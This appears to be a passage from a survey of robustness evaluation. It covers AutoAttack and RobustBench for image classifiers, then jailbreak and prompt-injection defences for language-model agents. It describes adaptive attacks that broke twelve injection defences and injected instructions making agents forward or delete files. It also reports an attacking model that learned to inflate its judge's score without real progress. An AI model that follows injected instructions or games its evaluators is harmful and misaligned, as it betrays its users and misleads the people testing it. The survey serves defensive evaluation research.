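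Average accuracy can also hide weak classes. Croce and colleagues found large differences between CIFAR-10 classes, with accuracy on "deer" falling especially far under L∞ attacks.

The ranking shows each entry's accuracy on unaltered images but has no ordinary models for comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds them to show how much accuracy robust models give up. It finds that the newest robust models are closer to ordinary models in accuracy than early ones were, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

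### The objection that AutoAttack is easy to detect

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz and colleagues (2021) call AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong". They report that even simple detectors catch its perturbations almost perfectly, and argue that the attack would therefore be very unlikely to succeed in practice.

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) explains how a detector can learn to recognise AutoAttack's perturbations from an image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. The perturbations have no obvious pattern in the pixels, but they change the strengths of these waves systematically.

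AutoAttack's losses depend only on the classifier, so it is not designed to evade detectors. A high detection rate against AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who also targets the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks often evaded the four detectors they tested, although Lorenz and colleagues' detector was not among them.

Detecting AutoAttack's images also does not establish whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, which is what RobustBench is meant to test. The ball around an image may contain many other adversarial examples that the detector would accept.

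The objection is still partly right. AutoAttack's success rate does not predict how often an attack would get past a classifier and a detector together, and a detector may well stop people who run the published code unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that perturbations within the 8/255 budget can alter what people see, which gives some support to the complaint that the budget is too large.

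### Giving the attack a harmless wrong answer

AutoAttack's code and settings are public, so a designer can fit a defence to them, intentionally or not. Dummy-class defences are a recent example. They give a ten-class model twenty outputs by pairing each class with a dummy class, such as "cat" with "dummy cat". The model learns to put ordinary cat images in "cat" and attacked ones in "dummy cat". When the model is used, it reports both as "cat".

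Suppose the logits are 4 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". An attack designed only to bring "cat" below some other output can stop after lowering it to 2.5. The highest output is then "dummy cat", which is mapped back to "cat", so the final prediction is unchanged. To cause a real error, the attacker must make another label's logit higher than both.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, published an attack on this design in March 2026. Its loss has one term that lowers the true label's logit and another that lowers its dummy partner's. The weight on the first term is:

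α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (zᵧ − z_dummy)))

The second term is weighted by 1 − α, so the attack concentrates on whichever is currently higher, the true label or the dummy. With c = 2, a lead of 1 for the true label gives α = 0.88, and a lead of 1 for the dummy gives α = 0.12. Yu and colleagues found that a smooth weight worked better than switching abruptly between the two terms.

They attacked models trained with DUCAT, a dummy-class method from 2024 that designers can add to existing kinds of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 8/255.

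| Training combined with DUCAT | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 88.81 | 62.71 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.65 | 57.81 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-10 | 89.51 | 63.80 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| PGD training, CIFAR-100 | 70.71 | 29.56 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |

AutoAttack overestimated the first model's robustness by 29 points. It also ranked the three CIFAR-10 models in the wrong order. The MART version scored lowest under AutoAttack but is the most robust of the three under DAWA. All three end up below the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' much older network scores under AutoAttack, although the networks also differ in ways other than training.

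A caption in the same paper gives slightly different figures for the first model (56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA), but the gap is still about 30 points.

A tester could also merge each pair of outputs by keeping the larger logit, then run AutoAttack on the ten that remain. The attack would then be searching for real errors. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking a combined output is not enough, but they give no separate result for it. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from the weighting and how much from searching for real errors.

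### A cheaper attack on 105 models

AutoAttack is slow on large models. Pan and colleagues estimate that testing the two leading CIFAR-10 entries takes about 115 and 177 hours on a single V100, an older data-centre graphics processor.

The constraint-relaxation attack temporarily allows perturbations larger than the limit. If the limit is 8 levels, the attack may change each pixel value by up to 12 levels for the first ten steps and up to 8 for the next ten. It then pulls the image back to within 4 levels for one step and continues with a limit of 8. In each later round of 30 steps, it halves the extra allowance. After every step, it clips a copy of the image to the real limit and checks whether that copy fools the model, so the final image always stays within the limit.

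The new attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of the 105 models, but usually by only about 0.1 percentage points. On the leading CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59%, a difference of 12 images in 10,000. Chance does not fully explain the differences. On another model, the new attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed, and AutoAttack failed on ten of those with each of 100 random seeds.

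The saving in computation is much larger. The new attack used on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The table gives the figures for one CIFAR-10 model, with each attack run separately.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 67.73% | 5,344 | 1,322 |
| APGD with DLR | 67.78% | 649 | 642 |
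| Square | 74.05% | 3,873 | 0 |
| Constraint relaxation | 67.55% | 104 | 62 |

When Pan and colleagues removed the relaxation of the limit and kept everything else, accuracy on the leading model was 73.71%, the same as under AutoAttack. The relaxation therefore accounts for the last tenth of a point of the drop in accuracy, while the attack's speed seems to come from the rest of its design.

Much of the saving comes from omitting Square. Inside AutoAttack, Square sends 5,000 queries for each image that is still correctly classified, which accounts for about 3,400 of the 5,344 forward passes on this model. It adds almost nothing on this model, since APGD with DLR alone comes within 0.05 points of the full suite. But Square protects AutoAttack when gradients are useless, and it caused most of the drop in accuracy on the model from Xiao and colleagues. The constraint-relaxation attack relies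 entirely on gradients. Because RobustBench excludes the defences most likely to mask them, success on its models is little evidence that the new attack could replace AutoAttack on an unfamiliar defence.

### Scores from altered versions of the test

Two papers from 2026 report CIFAR-10 figures at 8/255 above the leaderboard's 73.71%, but neither used the standard test.

Wang adds a new final layer to existing robust models. He reports a score of 76.4% for the one based on Bartoldson and colleagues' network, compared with 74.1% for the unmodified network. To save computing time, he tested both with a quarter of the CIFAR test images, 40 attack steps instead of 100, and no FAB. He estimates that these shortcuts raise scores by about half a point, but argues that the comparison is fair because he tested the original models the same way.

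Equal settings do not make the attack equally strong on both models, though. Wang acknowledges that the new layer's discrete choices spoil the gradients, so he attacked smoother substitutes and ran the Square attack on the real model. Shortening the search could therefore miss more adversarial examples on the new models than on the originals. The smallest gain he reports, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, amounts to only ten of the 2,500 test images.

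On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues' model scored 58.3% on the shortened test and one from Amini and colleagues scored 58.5%, although the leaderboard ranks them first and sixth. Wang drew his own sample of 5,000 images, for which the standard error is about 0.7 points, so a difference of 0.2 points is too small to show which model is better.

Habibi and colleagues report a score of 76.63% for a network without adversarial training or purification. The network's internal units start in random states, so the researchers used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with 20 draws per gradient. They present leaderboard scores only as context and do not claim a direct comparison.

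Habibi and colleagues compare their result with DiffPure's 71.29% under the same version of AutoAttack. But DiffPure's score fell sharply when researchers retested it with fully computed gradients, so a model can score high on this test and still be much less robust than its score suggests. Habibi and colleagues also ran Square, transfer attacks and longer versions of PGD, which are useful checks, but their claim still needs to be tested with an attack that someone else designs for this network.

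### A minimum test or a final verdict

AutoAttack is a useful minimum test because a low score proves that a defence is not robust. Researchers would probably not have published many of the inflated figures in the 2020 study if they had been able to run it first. Limited compute is a weak reason to skip it, since a tester can start with a few hundred images and stop if accuracy collapses.

Some researchers also treat a high score as conclusive. Pang and colleagues mention the objection from Lorenz and colleagues, but still call a top rank on RobustBench "compelling evidence" that a method works. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, that view is largely justified at the stated norm and budget. A differently designed attack changed most of the 105 scores by only about a tenth of a point, which suggests that attacks of this kind would find few further weaknesses.

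A high AutoAttack score is less reliable for a defence with an unusual mechanism. The dummy-class model, for example, scored 58.61%, at least twice the true figure. Before accepting a high score, a reader should check that AutoAttack's definition of success matches a real error by the system and that gradients pass through every part of the system. If either is in doubt, the defence should also be tested with an adaptive attack.

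Small differences in rank mean little even among ordinary models. With 10,000 test images, a score near 70% has a standard error of almost half a percentage point. In Pan and colleagues' results, a model from Bai and colleagues scores 68.06% under AutoAttack and one from Cui and colleagues scores 67.73%. Their order reverses under the constraint-relaxation attack, with scores of 67.35% and 67.55%.

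## Testing defences of language models

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. Injections matter most for agents, language models that can act through tools, because an injected instruction can make an agent forward or delete private files.

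Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that attacks on large language models (LLMs) are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. One reason is that there is no agreed norm for limiting how much an attacker may change the input. Image researchers need such a limit because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on a classifier. A harmful answer from an LLM is a failure whatever the input was, so nearly any text counts as a valid attack.

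Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't change a token (a word or part of a word) by a small amount, as they can a pixel value. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, uses the gradient only to suggest token swaps, then tries many and keeps the best. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens. People often find better attacks on language models by trial and error than GCG does, whereas on images simple algorithms easily beat people.

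### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A program can check whether a classifier's label is wrong, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Early studies searched the answer for set phrases. Most now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to the attacker.

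Judging errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, and a judge correctly labels 18 of them but also counts 3% of the 980 failures as successes. It reports about 47 successes, of which about 29 are mistakes, so the success rate appears to be 4.7% instead of 2%.

An attack that optimises the judge's score will also exploit the judge's mistakes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to raise its score without making any progress against the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. A judge can also miss successful attacks when the defence filters answers with a similar model. Harmful answers that get past the filter then tend to get past the judge too, and the defence looks nearly perfect.

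Prompt injections are easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and travel tasks, works this way. Nasr and colleagues still found cases that the automatic check scored wrongly, and human judges had to settle appeals.

### Measuring stealthiness in text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is:

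perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. GCG usually produces gibberish with a very high perplexity, so a simple threshold can catch it. Attacks written by people read like ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter does not catch them.

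Averaging perplexity over a whole text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If an email has 980 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and 20 gibberish tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole email is only about 23. Scoring short stretches separately avoids this, but harmless code, tables and serial numbers will cause more false alarms.

Similarity of meaning is usually the cosine between two vectors, u and v, that a neural network computes from the original and the altered text:

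similarity = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score near 1 suggests that the two texts mean nearly the same thing. The score suits attacks that reword a request, but it can stay high when a single "not" reverses the meaning, or when someone adds one sentence to a long document. Many attacks also have no original text to compare with.

The third measure is whether a filter trained to recognise attacks flags the text. The result applies only to that filter at that threshold. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested two such filters in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. PromptGuard had an AUROC of 0.92 on one benchmark but flagged 89% of harmless texts. Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.00 on another but missed 69% of injections, because its threshold was wrong for that benchmark.

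On the first benchmark, Attention Tracker initially missed no injections. When Jia and colleagues designed an attack against both the filter and the model behind it, the filter missed up to 96% of them. In the simplest version of this attack, every text that evaded the filter also made the model carry out the injected task.

None of these measures shows whether a person would notice the attack, but this often matters less than it does for images, because an agent may read a page that its user never opens.

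### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, re-tested twelve defences in October 2025. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the table, the figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, the four filters and MELON come from AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. For these defences, the "earlier test" is AgentDojo's own fixed attack, as run by Nasr and colleagues. For the others, it is the original result, where Nasr and colleagues or Jia and colleagues state one.

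| Type | Defence | How it works | Earlier test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
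| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | near 0% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Separate classifier | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Separate classifier | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Separate classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 28% | 90% |
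| Secret | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input | near 0% | over 80% |
| Secret | MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

Data Sentinel's last figure is the accuracy with which the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it is roughly the same as for an undefended model. Because the benchmarks differ, the table can't be used to rank the defences.

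All four kinds of attack repeatedly propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates and adjust. They differ in who or what proposes the texts and in how many tries are allowed.

- The gradient attack was GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used only on RPO, with 96% success.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed texts, saw the defended system's answers and learned from its scores. It had 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case, or 160 tries.
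- The search attack kept a pool of promising texts and asked a language model to improve on them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about the defence. Giving the attacking model information about how MELON worked raised this to 95%.

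The attack's success also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates, but they did not test that. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 74% without a defence to 39%.

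### How much the human testers added

People and the search attack were tested on the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, roughly two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two.

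The contest results don't reliably show how much each defence helped. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% with it. This doesn't show that Spotlighting made the model more vulnerable, since different people may have attempted the two versions, and contestants had a reason to resubmit shorter versions of successful attacks.

For GPT-5, the success rate on one task was 0.0% both with and without the Protect AI filter. If people defeated every challenge, as Nasr and colleagues report, fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeded on this task, a rate that rounds to 0.0%. "Humans succeeded 100% of the time" therefore means that someone eventually defeated each challenge, even if very few attempts succeeded.

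### Why fixed lists gave such low rates

A fixed attack can fail because of the model rather than the defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have shown a 0% attack success rate, including one that did nothing. The search attack, which could adapt after each failure, succeeded against the same undefended model 75% of the time.

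Published lists of attacks also become less useful over time. They contain texts that worked on earlier models, and developers can train on them, so a low attack success rate may show only that the model has learned those examples. Three of the twelve defences were trained on prepared attacks, and all three failed against new ones at least 96% of the time. Adversarial training works better for images because the attack runs inside the training loop and changes along with the model.

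A large set of attacks can still cover only a few techniques. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working injections and the other 4,282, but the model retrained on the larger set did worse against unfamiliar attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers think the first tool mostly reworded a few tricks. Its checks for variety compared wording, which can change a lot while the technique stays the same. Forty tasks is a small sample, though the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups.

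Jia and colleagues found an even narrower test in the original evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign, a forerunner of MetaSecAlign. These relied mainly on a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. The reported success rates under GCG were 4% against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign. With varied instructions, the same kind of attack succeeded 80% and 24% of the time on one benchmark, and a version adapted to the defences succeeded 100% and 46% of the time. These GCG tests used only 50 cases, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

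The designers' tests of StruQ and SecAlign's usefulness were also weak. They compared the defended models with an older model from a different family and found no loss of quality. Jia and colleagues compared each defended model with the same model before the defence was added. StruQ's answers won 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36%, whereas equally good models would each win about half the time.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues found similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, defeating eight defences with success rates above 50% on each. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for such tests, finds that most existing benchmarks still cannot fully evaluate a defence.

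### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may bring little progress, partly because nobody could measure it. Developers update commercial models without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They recommend studying smaller, well-defined problems, as image researchers did with norm-bounded perturbations.

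They also discuss the opposing view that researchers could have invented similar toy problems for text but chose to face real attackers, which makes the work harder but not worse. Prompt injection partly supports this view, because it is easier to judge whether an agent sent an email than whether an answer is harmful. The results from Nasr and colleagues support the pessimistic view, but Carlini and Tramèr worked on both papers, so the two are not independent.

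The claim that people outperform automated attacks may be becoming outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model through self-play to find weaknesses on a larger scale than manual testing allows.

### Cost, layers and limits on attempts

Defenders reply that an imperfect defence can still be worth having, for example if it makes attacks take too much effort. A rough measure of that effort is the median number of queries before the search attack first succeeded. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 13 without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate the effort needed where a defence often held. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if it can be broken with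 a day's work on ordinary hardware, but even a modest amount of extra effort may deter an opportunistic attacker.

A second reply is that real systems combine several safeguards. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, and improved safeguards lowered this to 1.4%. Both figures are shares of attacks, not of environments. With 2,200 attacks, 1.4% is about 31 successes, which could all be in one environment or spread across all of them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

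Layered defences help most when they don't all depend on a language model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can check for a stored password, but not for every kind of harmful answer.

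Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks, but the poor results for the twelve defences the study tested do not apply to them.

The third reply is to limit repeated attempts, such as by suspending an account after several suspicious requests. This can work against jailbreaks but is less useful against injections, because an attacker can plant one text where thousands of agents will read it. If each agent has a 1% chance of following the injected instructions, about 100 of 10,000 will do so, even though no account has made suspicious requests.

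### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Attempts are seldom independent, however. The table compares published results for Anthropic's Claude models with the results expected from the first attempt if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Opus 4.6 test involved an agent operating a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards. The others used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company.

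| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Reported success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Every reported rate is below the prediction, most likely because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in 43% of scenarios, compared with 63% if the chance were 1% in every scenario. Rewording the same failed trick has a similar effect, since the later attempts add little chance of success.

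*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark in which the attacker reads each reply and changes its approach. Counting only the attacker's first turn gave success rates of 0–1%, a poor measure of how often an attacker succeeds once it can use what the first reply revealed. Testers should therefore measure success after many attempts directly instead of calculating it from the success rate of the first attempt.

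### What developers report

Developers publish such results in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. Anthropic's 2026 cards separate results by setting and by whether extra safeguards were on, and some also give results after many attempts. The setting can matter most. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. In the graphical interface, the extra safeguards only lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

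Later system cards show large improvements in resistance to prompt injection during web browsing. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, released in July 2026, with extended reasoning on in both cases. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that, with safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Willison (2026) similarly points out that 6,000 failed attempts in a different test give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

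OpenAI's cards have given less detail. VentureBeat reports that the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 had a single robustness score, for known attacks on one kind of tool. The score fell from 0.998 for the previous model to 0.963, which means the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. The GPT-5.6 card separated direct attacks in the chat from attacks through tools and outside content. The second kind succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic's card reports an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times that of Opus 5.

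In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks, including one for prompt injection, that lets outsiders compare models without relying on the developers' own model cards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from NVIDIA. NVIDIA, whose model came last, helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the benchmarks. Gray Swan also carries out private evaluations for AI developers, but it says that it funds the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control.
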